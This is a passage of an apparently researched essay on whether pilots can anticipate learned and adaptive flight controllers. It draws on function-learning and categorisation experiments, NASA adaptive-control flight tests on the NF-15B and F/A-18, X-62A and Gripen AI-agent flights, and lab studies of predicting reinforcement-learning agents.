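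Such an expectation can be wrong even if the policy is working perfectly. Suppose a learned policy starts to ease the climb at the distance below the target altitude that a 0.05 g level-off requires. That distance is about 86 feet at a climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute and 345 feet at 2,000. A crew that has only seen climbs between those rates, and extrapolates in a straight line, will expect about 605 feet at 3,000 feet per minute. The aircraft will begin easing about 780 feet below the target, three and a half seconds sooner than the crew expects.

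The policy may have trained on thousands of climbs at 3,000 feet per minute, but the crew is at the edge of its own experience and could not tell this from the declared training range. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) note in *Unifying Principles of Generalization* that standard neural networks lack people's strong bias toward straight lines. Even a ReLU network, which does extrapolate in a straight line, starts that line at the edge of its own training data rather than at the edge of the crew's experience.

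### More than one input

The level-off policy is a function of four continuous variables, and Harris and Minda (2005) remarked in *Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts and Off-The-Shelf Category-Learning Models* that researchers had not yet carefully investigated how people learn functions of two or more.

In a more recent experiment, described in *The Benefits of Staying Local*, Xiao and Bramley had students move two sliders to bring a third quantity into a target zone that kept shifting. The experiment used six relationships between the sliders and that quantity, with 40 moves for each. Students hit the target an average of 23 times out of 40 when each slider had a straight-line effect and the two effects added up, but only nine times when the effects were curved and multiplied each other. They also predicted the third quantity more accurately when the effects added up than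 when they multiplied. A policy in which weight matters more at low airspeed than at high airspeed has this harder kind of relationship.

All 32 students whose data the researchers analysed preferred to cope by changing one slider at a time. A pilot watching a learned policy can't separate the inputs this way, because weight and airspeed tend to rise together.

### The same fire, two answers

People sometimes learn a relationship in pieces and fail to connect them. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning. The best-known examples come from firefighting, where crews may light a fire, called a back-burn, in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. Any fire tends to spread uphill and with the wind, so when the wind blows downhill, the fire's direction depends on which effect is stronger.

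Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked expert firefighters to predict how simulated bush fires would spread. The experts were usually accurate but made some large errors. They expected a fire to spread uphill against the wind when it was described as a back-burn, but downhill when a physically identical fire was described as one to be controlled.

The experts had learned each rule on fires where it worked. Crews light back-burns only in light winds, when slope usually matters more than wind, and most fires that need controlling occur in strong winds. The rules failed when a fire of one kind occurred in conditions typical of the other.

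Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) recreated this in the laboratory with non-experts. Participants learned the U-shaped relationship between the speed of a downhill wind and the speed of a fire on a slope. As the wind strengthens, it slows the fire's progress uphill until wind and slope balance, then drives the fire downhill faster and faster. Most examples from the falling half of the curve were labelled "back-burn", and most from the rising half were labelled "to be controlled". The label had no effect on the correct answer. Two comparison groups each learned only one half of the curve.

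In the final test, the people who had learned both halves gave different answers for the same wind depending on the label. Under each label, they answered much like the comparison group that had seen only that half. They had learned what happens in a strong wind, but they didn't use that knowledge when the label was "back-burn".

A crew could pick up a similar habit from its schedule. Suppose a learned policy levels off earlier when the aircraft is heavy, and does not take the time of day as an input. If the aircraft is usually heavy on overnight flights and light on short daytime ones, pilots might come to expect an early level-off at night. They would then expect it too early on a half-empty overnight flight, but predict it correctly at the same weight in the afternoon.

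Not everyone partitions their knowledge by context. *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (Yang and Lewandowsky, 2003) reports four experiments on sorting objects into categories. A significant proportion of participants partitioned, and what they knew in one context had no effect on their answers in another. The same person may also partition at one time and not at another. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, people learned to predict the position of a target that followed a wave, and some relied on the context in one test but ignored it in the next. Testing a pilot once would therefore not settle whether that pilot partitions. Difficulty also seems to matter, since in related experiments partitioning was absent only when people learned the task quickly and became very good at it.

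### A collection of straight lines

The preference for straight lines and the splitting of curves may have a common cause. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004), in *Population of Linear Experts*, proposed that people approximate a complicated relationship with a collection of simple linear rules, which the model calls experts. A separate process, the gate, learns which expert is most accurate for which inputs. To make a prediction, the person picks one expert and uses its answer. Harris and Minda write this choice, in a related model of their own, as

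P(*k*) = exp(φ*G*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φ*G*ⱼ)

where P(*k*) is the chance of picking expert *k*, *G*ₖ is the gate's estimate of how well that expert will do in this situation, and φ is how consistently the person picks the best one.

Suppose a pilot has two rules that seem equally suitable, one predicting that a level-off will start 250 feet early and the other 350 feet. According to the model, the pilot will answer 250 on some occasions and 350 on others, but hardly ever 300, which is about what blending the rules would give every time. Kalish and colleagues tested this by repeating the same question, and in three experiments the answers fell into separate clusters. Lucas and colleagues point out that this happened without any context label, and even where a single curve would have explained all the examples.

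Later variations of the firefighting task weakened the broader claims for the model. In *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts*, Proulx, Hélie and colleagues (2007) added irrelevant information to the display, and fewer people partitioned. Some of those who did used curved rules instead of straight ones. With more training sessions, straight-line partitioning disappeared. The curved kind seemed to come from misjudging where the U-shaped relationship turns. Proulx and colleagues still think people switch between several rules, but not that the rules are always straight or that everyone uses them.

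Harris and Minda also accept the general idea but argue that the original model has significant flaws. They replaced its gate with standard models of how people learn categories and reproduced several of the same effects in simulation, so the splitting doesn't depend on the details of one model.

The most useful of these findings for pilots is that practice helps. Crews see hundreds of ordinary level-offs, so any crude rules they start with should improve. Those rules are likely to last longest for unusual weights and speeds, where crews get little practice. Javaux gives a similar account of how pilots forget the rare conditions for a mode change.

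### What a label adds

Mode names might help pilots learn, as well as show them what is happening. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) asked people to learn which imaginary aliens to approach and which to avoid. Everyone received the same feedback, but some people also saw or heard a nonsense name for each kind of alien. They learned faster, although the names added no information to the feedback. Learning a nonverbal association with each kind did not speed up learning in this way.

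Names can also mislead. Busemeyer and colleagues found that people learn a relationship best when the quantities' names suggest the right direction and worst when they suggest the wrong one. For instance, people expect quantities called "price" and "quality" to rise together and struggle when one falls as the other rises, though they eventually adjust. By the same logic, a display that called one of the policy's outputs "climb priority" would give the crew an expectation before they had seen the policy fly.

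This evidence applies only partly to cockpit annunciators. It supports using names in training, where an instructor can say "capture" each time the aircraft begins to level off. In flight, a name helps only if the pilot reads it, and pilots often miss changes on the annunciator. The laboratory names also marked real, clearly separated categories, as mode names do. A learned policy that gradually reduces the climb rate has no clear boundary for a name to mark.

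The firefighting experiments suggest that adding names to continuous behaviour could confuse people. The names "back-burn" and "to be controlled" divided a single smooth relationship into two ranges and led people to give contradictory answers about it. An annunciator that labelled a learned policy's behaviour "normal" or "heavy" could cause the same confusion near the dividing line. The labels would help if the policy really behaved differently on each side.

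### Names that users invent

When a system's behaviour has no official names, users make up their own. Tesla drivers say "phantom braking" when the car brakes hard for no reason they can see, and researchers have recorded the term in interviews with users of the company's driving software. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints about unexpected braking. The interviews and complaints show that many drivers recognised the same behaviour, but not how often it occurred, since people who have had no trouble rarely write to a regulator.

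Drivers also trade explanations online, such as shadows under bridges or oncoming lorries, but these are anecdotes until someone tests them. The example is an imperfect match for a learned flight controller because the software at that time combined neural networks with a good deal of conventional code.

The nearest equivalent from aviation is the pilots' phrase "kill the capture", which describes a trap in mode-based automation. So users invent names whether or not the designers have supplied any. No published study appears to have collected the names pilots give to a learned flight controller's behaviour.

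The term "phantom braking" describes an outcome. A driver who knows it is prepared to keep a foot near the accelerator and can warn another driver in two words, but can't use it to predict when the car will brake. A driver may also misapply the term when the car brakes for a real hazard the driver hasn't noticed, and override the braking.

"It levels off early when we're heavy" is more specific because it includes a condition. A pilot can use it to predict the next level-off and can find out if it is wrong.

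Pilots may distort such a rule when they pass it on. Lucas and colleagues describe experiments in which each person learned a relationship from the answers of the person before. Whatever the first person saw, including a U-shaped curve or random points, later people's answers tended to drift toward a rising straight line. Unlike the people in those experiments, pilots can check a rule they hear from a colleague against their own flights. But many crews might pass on a rule about a rare situation before anyone can check it.

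### The price of a wrong boundary

Even rough categories can help a crew predict what the policy will do. Suppose the policy starts to ease the climb 200 feet early at 50 tonnes and 10 feet earlier for each extra tonne, and that flights are evenly spread between 50 and 70 tonnes. A crew with no categories expects 300 feet every time and is wrong by 50 feet on average. A second crew expects 250 feet when the aircraft is "light" (under 60 tonnes) and 350 feet when it is "heavy", which halves the average error to 25 feet. A third crew uses the same two figures but doesn't call the aircraft heavy until 65 tonnes, and its average error is 37.5 feet, still smaller than that of the crew with no categories.

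An update then retrains the policy, and weight has much less effect on when the climb eases. It eases 280 feet early at 50 tonnes and 320 feet early at 70 tonnes.

| What the crew expects | Average error before the update (feet) | Average error after the update (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet at every weight | 50 | 10 |
| "Light" or "heavy", divided at 60 tonnes | 25 | 40 |
| "Light" or "heavy", divided at 65 tonnes | 38 | 43 |

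Before the update, a one-word label halves the error, and even a badly placed boundary between categories is better than none. After the update, both crews with categories do worse than the crew that never had any.

The two crews with categories would also have trouble understanding each other. At 62 tonnes, a pilot from one expects 350 feet and a pilot from the other expects 250, while the aircraft does 320 before the update. If they flew together, they could agree that "it's early when heavy" and still expect different things. A mode name such as "capture" would at least have a definition they could look up.

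Crews might be slow to drop a category after an update. In *Competing Strategies in Categorization* (Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths, 2000), people first learned to rely on a predictor that was fairly accurate but not perfect. They then saw a diagram of a more complicated relationship that would have given the right answer every time. People who had settled on the easier rule resisted changing it. A notice that the policy has been retrained is much less helpful to a crew than that diagram was to the participants, because it doesn't supply a better rule.

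An update to mode-based logic can also make pilots' habits out of date, but its developers know which rules they changed and can list them. The developers of a learned policy would have to run the old and new versions side by side to find out where pilots will notice a change.

### Mode confusion without an annunciator?

A pilot who wrongly classes a situation as "heavy" makes an error much like mode confusion, but has no display to check, because the category exists only in the pilots' conversation.

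However, picking the wrong category usually has smaller consequences than mistaking the mode. In the example, a pilot who picks the wrong category at 62 tonnes misjudges the start of the level-off by 70 feet, whereas a pilot who doesn't know that the selected altitude has been cancelled may watch the aircraft climb through it. If the policy is smooth, picking the wrong category matters least near the boundary between categories, where people are most likely to disagree.

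A steep response or an on-off input removes this protection, which makes the lack of an annunciator a serious disadvantage. Pilots might not have a category for such a case, since they form categories from what they have seen.

### Flying by feel

Defenders of learned policies can reply that pilots already master how an aircraft responds to the stick without having names for the different responses. Lucas and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where people in a rental car quickly learn how hard to press the accelerator.

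Xiao and Bramley's experiment suggests that people extrapolate from their recent moves. The students did well and badly on much the same relationships as a simple model that based each move on a straight line through only the last two. Such a line stays accurate over small moves, even when the whole relationship is curved. A pilot flying by hand can correct every fraction of a second in the same way, without knowing the complete curve.

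But the method depends on continually trying small actions and seeing the results, whereas a pilot supervising a controller mostly watches.

Pilots also use some names. An aircraft in level flight needs the least power at one speed, and more power to fly faster or slower. This curve is U-shaped, like the firefighters' curve, and feel is unreliable on the slow side because slowing down further takes more power instead of less. Instructors call the slow side the region of reversed command, and they teach students to recognise it and demonstrate it in the air. The boundary comes from physics and flight tests, so every pilot of that aircraft learns the same one. A manufacturer could find the places where a learned policy's response changes direction and name them in the same way, but it would have to recheck the boundaries each time it retrained the policy.

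## What did pilots report when they flew with neural-network and adaptive flight controls?

Pilots flying by hand learn how an aircraft responds by moving the stick and seeing what happens. NASA has put neural networks and other adaptive controllers between the stick and the control surfaces of fighter jets and recorded what test pilots thought. These controllers changed their own parameters during the flights, so some of what the pilots found unpredictable would not occur with a learned controller whose parameters stay fixed.

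### Two rating scales

Test pilots usually rate handling from 1 (best) to 10 on a scale set out in Cooper and Harper's *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969). The pilot flies a defined task to a defined standard. The rating expresses how much physical or mental compensation this took, according to Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight*. Ratings of 1 to 3 (Level 1) mean the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. Level 2 covers 4 to 6, Level 3 covers 7 to 9, and a 10 means the pilot loses control during part of the task.

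A second scale, from 1 to 6, covers pilot-induced oscillation, which is unwanted oscillation caused by the pilot's own corrections. For example, if an aircraft is slightly low and responds late to the stick, the pilot may pull, see nothing happen and pull harder. The aircraft then overshoots the right height, and the pilot pushes too hard to bring it back. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues describe the pilot's inputs in such an oscillation as 180 degrees out of phase with the error the pilot is trying to correct.

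| Oscillation rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No undesirable motion |
| 2 | Undesirable motion that does not affect the task |
| 3 | Undesirable motion, typically after abrupt inputs, that affects the task |
| 4 | Oscillation that does not grow |
| 5 | Growing oscillation when the pilot makes abrupt inputs or tries to control tightly |
| 6 | Growing oscillation in normal control |

Neither scale measures how well a pilot can anticipate the aircraft. A rating gets worse when the pilot has to compensate, whether because the response is unpredictable or because the aircraft is sluggish in a way the pilot understands perfectly. The pilots' comments are therefore as important as their ratings.

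### The NF-15B flights

In 2006, NASA flew the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, with three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the tests. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal aircraft, and the networks added corrections to the controller's commands. When the difference in motion exceeded a threshold, the networks adjusted their weights to reduce it, which required no information about what had failed.

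The engineers simulated two kinds of failure in flight. One altered the signals to the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, and made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The other froze the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail. The two halves normally move together to raise or lower the nose, so with one frozen, pulling the stick also rolled the aircraft.

Two test pilots flew each task with no failure, then with a failure and the networks off, and finally with the networks on. In the formation task, they flew level beside another aircraft, lining up its wingtip with the canopy. In the tracking task, they kept a gunsight on an F-18 in a 3g turn. They rated how well they could move to the target position (gross acquisition) and hold it (fine tracking).

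The most severe canard failure worsened Pilot A's oscillation rating in formation flight from 1 to 4, and the networks brought it back to 1. He called the response with the networks "very predictable" and much like the aircraft's response without the failure. His ratings in the 3g turn improved slightly, but he still had trouble predicting the sideways motion that followed his pitch inputs.

Pilot B was less impressed. In formation, his fine-tracking rating improved from 4 to 2 with the networks on, but his gross-acquisition rating worsened from 3 to 4. In the 3g turn, he found pitch control slightly better and sideways control worse.

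The stabilator failures divided the pilots more sharply. These are their oscillation ratings in formation, including the canard failure for comparison.

| Failure | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 in gross acquisition, 1 in fine tracking |
| Stabilator frozen at its trim position | 3 | 4, then 3 | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
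| Stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
| Stabilator frozen 4 degrees from trim | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

Pilot B also gave Level 3 ratings of 7 for fine tracking in roll in the two middle cases. Pilot A gave a rating of "4, then 3" because he noticed during the task that the aircraft handled much better after about 30 seconds. The recorded network weights changed substantially at around that time.

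In the 3g turn, Pilot A's gross acquisition improved with the networks on. With the stabilator failed at its trim position, his rating went from 5 to 3, although he saw a tendency to oscillate that he hadn't seen without the networks. Pilot B's oscillation rating in pitch worsened from 2 to 5 with the same failure. He said the task was hard to evaluate and that his rating was changing as he flew it. Bomben and colleagues suggest this may have been because the networks were still learning. He rated fine tracking in pitch 4, then 3, then 5.

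Differences in flying technique may explain part of the disagreement. Pilot B said he didn't feel the tendency to oscillate when he flew less aggressively. The networks learned from errors, and aggressive flying produced larger errors, so two pilots with the same failure could end up flying with different network weights.

The paper concludes that the networks did not harm handling when nothing had failed. With a frozen stabilator, they somewhat reduced the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch. The conventional controller handled the failures fairly well by itself, so it was hard to tell how much the networks contributed. The engineers also had to tune the system extensively for this aircraft, which they acknowledge contradicts the promise of handling unforeseen failures.

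The tests have other weaknesses. The pilots knew when the networks were on, because turning them on along with a failure could take 14 switch and button presses and a spoken check with the control room. They also flew the failures in order of increasing severity and got used to them. Bomben and colleagues recommend having guest pilots fly a large failure without that preparation.

### A controller that had not changed

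Pilot A's ratings for flying with the stabilator frozen at its trim position improved considerably with practice. On his first attempt, the networks were off, so the controller was fixed. He rated the two parts of the formation task 6 and 5 and called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch". When he flew the same failure on a later flight, still with the networks off, he rated both parts 3.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, attribute the improvement to familiarity. The controller hadn't changed between the two flights, but the pilot had unknowingly begun moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll that came with each pitch input.

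To investigate Pilot B's roll oscillations, the researchers then took the network weights recorded at the end of each formation task, held them constant in a mathematical model of the aircraft, and calculated how the aircraft would respond to the stick. Normally, a sideways stick input makes an aircraft's roll rate build smoothly to a steady value. In the two cases where Pilot B had oscillated, the response was more complicated and weakened sharply when the stick moved back and forth quickly. The small pitching motion that accompanied each roll input was also reversed compared with the other cases.

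Most of the trouble came from one weight, which fed the aircraft's roll rate into the pitch command. The weight reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion. The network never learned that weight because the errors during the oscillation stayed below the threshold for learning. The engineers had set the threshold to stop the networks from adapting to small errors.

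So the changing response doesn't seem to have been the only cause of Pilot B's difficulty. Calculations indicate that the aircraft would still have been odd to fly if the engineers had frozen the weights at the end of the task. Nobody flew that version, so we don't know whether he would have got used to it.

### Complicated or changing?

A controller can be hard to predict because its mapping from situation to command is complicated, or because the mapping changes in flight. If the command is *a* = π(*s*, *θ*), where *s* is the situation and *θ* is the controller's parameters, only an adaptive controller can cause the second difficulty, because a frozen policy keeps *θ* constant.

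Two hypothetical aircraft show the difference between a response that is irregular but fixed and one that changes over time. In the first, an inch of stick gives a roll rate of 20 degrees per second at 300 knots, 14 at 330 and 22 at 360. A pilot will be surprised the first time, but the pattern is the same on every flight, so the pilot can learn it. In the second, an inch of stick gives the same roll rate at every speed, but that rate falls from 20 to 10 degrees per second over a minute as the controller adapts. The rule is simpler at any given moment, but a pilot relying on what the stick did a minute ago will expect twice the actual roll rate.

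More practice helps with the first aircraft, but it helps with the second only if the pilot can learn how *θ* changes. *θ* depends on the errors the controller has recently recorded. No instrument shows *θ*, so it resembles a mode that changes without being announced, except that it can take any value in a range.

One way to tell the two apart is to repeat the same manoeuvre in the same conditions. If the response differs, either something has changed inside the controller or an input has changed unnoticed. This works only if the pilot makes identical inputs, which is difficult for someone who is also learning.

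### Three adaptive controllers on an F/A-18

Changing parameters were easier to study in NASA's next set of flights, because the controllers had so few of them. In 2011, the agency flew an F/A-18 with a fixed controller and with three adaptive versions of it, none of which was a neural network in the usual sense. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes the design.

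The simplest version in effect had one changing parameter for pitch and one for roll. In roll, leaving out constants, it worked like this:

rate of change of *θ* = *learning rate* × *e* × *p*

Here *p* is the roll rate and *e* is the difference between the desired and actual roll rates. The controller then added *θ* × *p* to its command. The second version slowed learning during large motions and damped swings in *θ*. The third added another parameter in each axis to counter disturbances.

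Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls*, developed a formal measure of complexity and used it to compare the three controllers with the one on the NF-15B. The measure covers mathematical elements that need special care, such as filters and integrators; values that designers have to tune; and the number of inputs and outputs. Miller (2014), in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)*, reports that the F/A-18 design achieved similar improvements with a much less complex controller. This kind of complexity matters for design and certification, but it is different from how complicated the aircraft feels to a pilot.

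With no failure, Pilot A found the two simpler versions of the controller satisfactory in a 2g tracking task. He rated the third a 5 for gross acquisition, complaining of "a lot more bobble" than he had expected, and gave it an oscillation rating of 3. The recorded tracking error was only slightly worse than with the fixed controller, too small a difference to explain the rating. The third version's extra pitch parameter could explain it, because the parameter oscillated during the manoeuvre and directly altered the pilot's pitch commands. Hanson and colleagues conclude that this made the aircraft's pitch response less predictable to him.

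The researchers then simulated an 80 percent loss of pitch damping, the natural resistance to pitching motion. All three adaptive versions improved the two pilots' ratings for gross acquisition, but improved fine tracking little or not at all. Both pilots also said that all three generally lacked predictability. A controller can therefore make a damaged aircraft easier to fly without making it easy to predict, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

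The worst event occurred when Pilot A tried to hold formation using the second version with a simulated loss of roll damping. The wake from the lead aircraft's wingtip pushed his aircraft steadily to one side, which produced a lasting error *e*. *θ* started at the value that cancelled the failure, but when the aircraft rolled in one direction, the product of *e* and *p* drove *θ* to zero and the failure returned. About two seconds later, another roll in that direction pushed *θ* to the opposite of its correct value, which doubled the effect of the failure, and a severe oscillation followed.

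The pilot could hardly have predicted this from the stick and the instruments. He would have had to know the update rule, notice the effect of the wake and keep track of how the two combined over several seconds. He repeated the task, and the published rating comes from the second attempt. Hanson and colleagues say the first attempt may have led him to fly more gently on the second.

### When more complexity helped

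The third version did much better in a test where its extra parameter could help. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, describes a simulated failure that added some of the pilot's sideways stick input to the pitch command. In fine tracking, the three pilots' ratings stayed the same or improved with each more complex version. With the third version, their ratings matched those for the fixed controller with no failure. The extra parameter cancelled much of the pitching that the failure caused, and all three pilots needed less corrective stick.

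Two pilots flew with the left stabilator frozen, and their ratings followed no clear pattern. Both complained of poor predictability and sluggish pitch with the fixed controller. Pilot C still found predictability poor with adaptation. Pilot D called the third version predictable and said it felt like a "normal Hornet" except for its pitch sensitivity, but he gave every version the same rating.

When Pilot C flew the second version, its pitch parameter kept swinging instead of settling. He could still do the task well, but it took moderate compensation, compared with little for the simplest version, and he rated it one point worse. Schaefer and colleagues blame the changing parameter for the extra work. The third version had more parameters, but its pitch parameter stayed steadier because an added parameter absorbed some of the error.

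These tests do not support a simple rule that more complex controllers are harder to predict. The most complex one caused the most trouble on a healthy aircraft, but in another test it almost completely removed the effects of a failure. In several cases, pilots had difficulty when a parameter changed while they were trying to fly precisely. Each comparison used only one to three pilots, often with one attempt each, so individual technique could account for many of the differences of a point or two.

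NASA also borrowed a nuisance scale from a project on automatic collision avoidance to evaluate the adaptive controllers when the aircraft had no failures. The scale is structured like the Cooper-Harper and oscillation scales. Hanson and colleagues (2014) describe it as a way to categorise annoying side effects, such as changes in how the aircraft flies or how its systems operate. It comes closer to measuring automation surprise than a handling rating does, because a controller can behave unexpectedly without making a task harder. But pilots can also be annoyed by behaviour that is entirely predictable.

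### How quickly should a controller adapt?

*Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* describes a NASA simulator experiment in which a control surface failed and the controller took varying amounts of time to adapt. Pilots made larger pitch and roll errors and moved the stick more when adaptation took longer. Errors and stick movements were also greater while the controller was adapting. The paper recommends adapting as fast as possible because the software and the pilot are both adapting, each in response to what the other does.

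*Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting* (Trujillo and Gregory, 2013) reports a related experiment in which controllability ratings improved most when adaptation took three seconds. The experiment also tested displays that showed how much of the safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. Pilots held altitude less accurately with these displays and reported more mental demand, though Trujillo and Gregory think better awareness of the aircraft's state might outweigh these drawbacks. A display that explains a controller can help a pilot anticipate it, but reading the display takes attention away from flying.

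The advice to adapt quickly needs qualifying. Schaefer and colleagues trace the swings in Pilot C's pitch parameter during the F/A-18 flights partly to faster adaptation, which let the parameter jump whenever his inputs passed near zero. Pilots seem to do best with a controller that adapts quickly and then stops changing. Such a controller is difficult to design because one that can respond to a sudden failure can also respond to a gust, a wake or the pilot.

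A later series of F/A-18 flights provided a particularly clear case of a controller misinterpreting its pilot's inputs. The aircraft imitated NASA's Space Launch System rocket, using an adaptive controller that could halve or double the strength of its corrections. The controller strengthened them when the simulated rocket strayed from its course and weakened them when it detected vibration. In some simulated failures, the pilot needed a stronger response and moved the stick aggressively to get it. According to Miller, the controller treated those movements as vibration and weakened the response instead.

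### What carries over to a frozen policy

A frozen policy can't have the parameter swings that troubled the F/A-18 pilots, so the strongest complaints in these tests don't apply to it. However, a recurrent policy's memory can act like *θ* even though its weights are fixed. Developers can also retrain a policy between flights, which leaves a pilot with an out-of-date idea of how it behaves, though this change doesn't happen in the middle of a manoeuvre.

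The tests with fixed controllers are more relevant. They show that constancy alone doesn't make an aircraft predictable, because pilots called the fixed controllers unpredictable when a failure had changed how the aircraft responded. But some pilots adjusted. Pilot A did on the NF-15B, and so did a pilot in the rocket tests, who rated the unadapted controller a 5 for oscillation on his first attempt and a 3 on his second. Hanson and colleagues report that by then he had stopped trying to correct each error and was setting a steady pitch rate instead. This fits the laboratory evidence that people can learn a strange relationship if it stays constant, although he was partly avoiding the problem rather than learning to predict it.

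These fixed controllers were conventional designs, however, not large trained networks, and even the NF-15B's neural networks were little more than weighted sums of products of a few inputs. A deep network with many inputs could have a far more complicated mapping, and these flights can't show how quickly pilots would learn it.

The pilots were also flying by hand rather than supervising an autopilot. They called the aircraft predictable based on how it responded to their own stick inputs over the next second or so, whereas someone supervising a level-off has to anticipate the controller's behavior over half a minute. Supervisors also can't test their expectations with small stick inputs and see only one outcome per level-off, so they would probably take longer to learn what to expect.

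On the other hand, supervisors can't cause a pilot-induced oscillation unless they take over, so the NASA results are most relevant to the moment of takeover, if some learned or adaptive part of the system stays engaged. A crew that has only watched the controller would then have to learn how it responds to the stick, probably after something has gone wrong.

### Learned agents in the X-62A and the Gripen E

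More recent flights come closer to supervision, because a trained agent flies the aircraft while a pilot on board watches. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Agents trained by reinforcement learning began flying it in December 2022 under Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In September 2023, an agent flew it in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but DARPA says they did not need to during the dogfights.

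In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. It flew three times between 28 May and 3 June, the last time against a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range mock combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. As in the American tests, a safety pilot was on board.

These flights demonstrate that learned agents can fly demanding manoeuvres in real fighters, but they are much weaker evidence about whether pilots can anticipate those manoeuvres. Safety pilots intervene to prevent danger, so a pilot who never switches the agent off may have foreseen every turn, or may have been surprised repeatedly by manoeuvres that stayed within safe limits. An intervention would be equally ambiguous, because a pilot can see a dangerous manoeuvre coming and switch the agent off for that reason.

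In earlier flights with a jet trainer at the University of Iowa, the American programme did try to measure trust. An evaluation pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management task while sensors recorded physiological responses and where the pilot was looking. The researchers wanted to know how often the pilot looked up to check on the aircraft. A safety pilot in the front seat was carrying out the algorithm's instructions by hand, though the aircraft appeared to be flying itself.

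Such measurements show where a pilot's attention goes, not what the pilot expects. A pilot may stop checking an unpredictable controller because it has never caused harm, or keep watching a predictable one because the stakes are high.

Neither programme appears to have published how often safety pilots correctly predicted the agent's next manoeuvre. The X-62A's software also kept changing. DARPA reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. To measure anticipation, researchers would have to keep the agent constant, ask the pilot at set moments what the agent was about to do, as laboratory prediction studies do, and compare the answers with what the aircraft did.

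## How well do people predict learned agents compared with explicit rules?

In laboratory prediction studies, the learned agent usually plays a game or controls a simulated robot. A participant sees the agent's situation, usually as a paused scene or a list of numbers, and predicts what the agent will do. The researchers then compare the prediction with what the agent does.

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people recruited online watched learned agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. A third of them saw only the play, and the rest also got explanations of the agents' actions. Everyone then watched new play and predicted the agents' next action.

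Many studies of whether people understand an agent measure something other than how well they predict its actions. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read a summary of an agent's behaviour and picked the matching video out of three. They could succeed by telling a purposeful agent from a random one, without predicting its moves. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested how well 20 young adults answered questions from summaries of how several agents work together. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) included an agent with continuous actions, as a flight controller would have, but measured what observers inferred about the agent's learning, not what they expected it to do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants named an agent's next move "according to the explanation", so anyone who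 followed a wrong explanation would have given the move it implied, even if the agent would do something else.

### Tracing a policy and watching it

People can predict an agent's next action by following its written policy step by step or, if they have only watched the agent, by relying on experience. A policy can be easy to predict one way and hard to predict the other.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a small policy that makes a good example. It controls a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. From the car's position *x* and velocity *v*, the policy calculates a score for each of three actions and takes the highest:

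push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575

coast: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63

push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

If the car is at −0.5 and moving right at 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the policy pushes left. Each prediction takes six multiplications. Someone who watches for a few minutes may notice that the policy usually pushes the way the car is already going, and can then predict many of its actions without arithmetic.

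A system with explicit rules can also be hard to predict. Three short rules are easy to trace, but observers can't learn all of them by watching if one applies only in situations they never see. Hundreds of ordinary altitude captures could not have taught pilots the rule that applied when an air traffic controller changed their assigned altitude halfway through one.

### The closest direct comparison

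In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three written policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policies were a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests), a rule list (read from the top until a condition is met) and a simplified neural network. Participants traced each policy by hand to predict what it would do in five situations.

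Participants rated the tree and the rule list as easier to understand and use, and they finished sooner with both. These differences were statistically significant despite the small group (p < 0.0001). However, Silva and colleagues reported tests only of ratings and time, not of whether people predicted the tree's actions more accurately than the network's, which matters most for anticipation.

The participants also worked with a simplified network. The researchers had replaced its weights with on-off values to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The gap in tracing time would probably have been larger with the original weights. Even the full version had no hidden layers, so it was far simpler than most networks that engineers would consider for flight.

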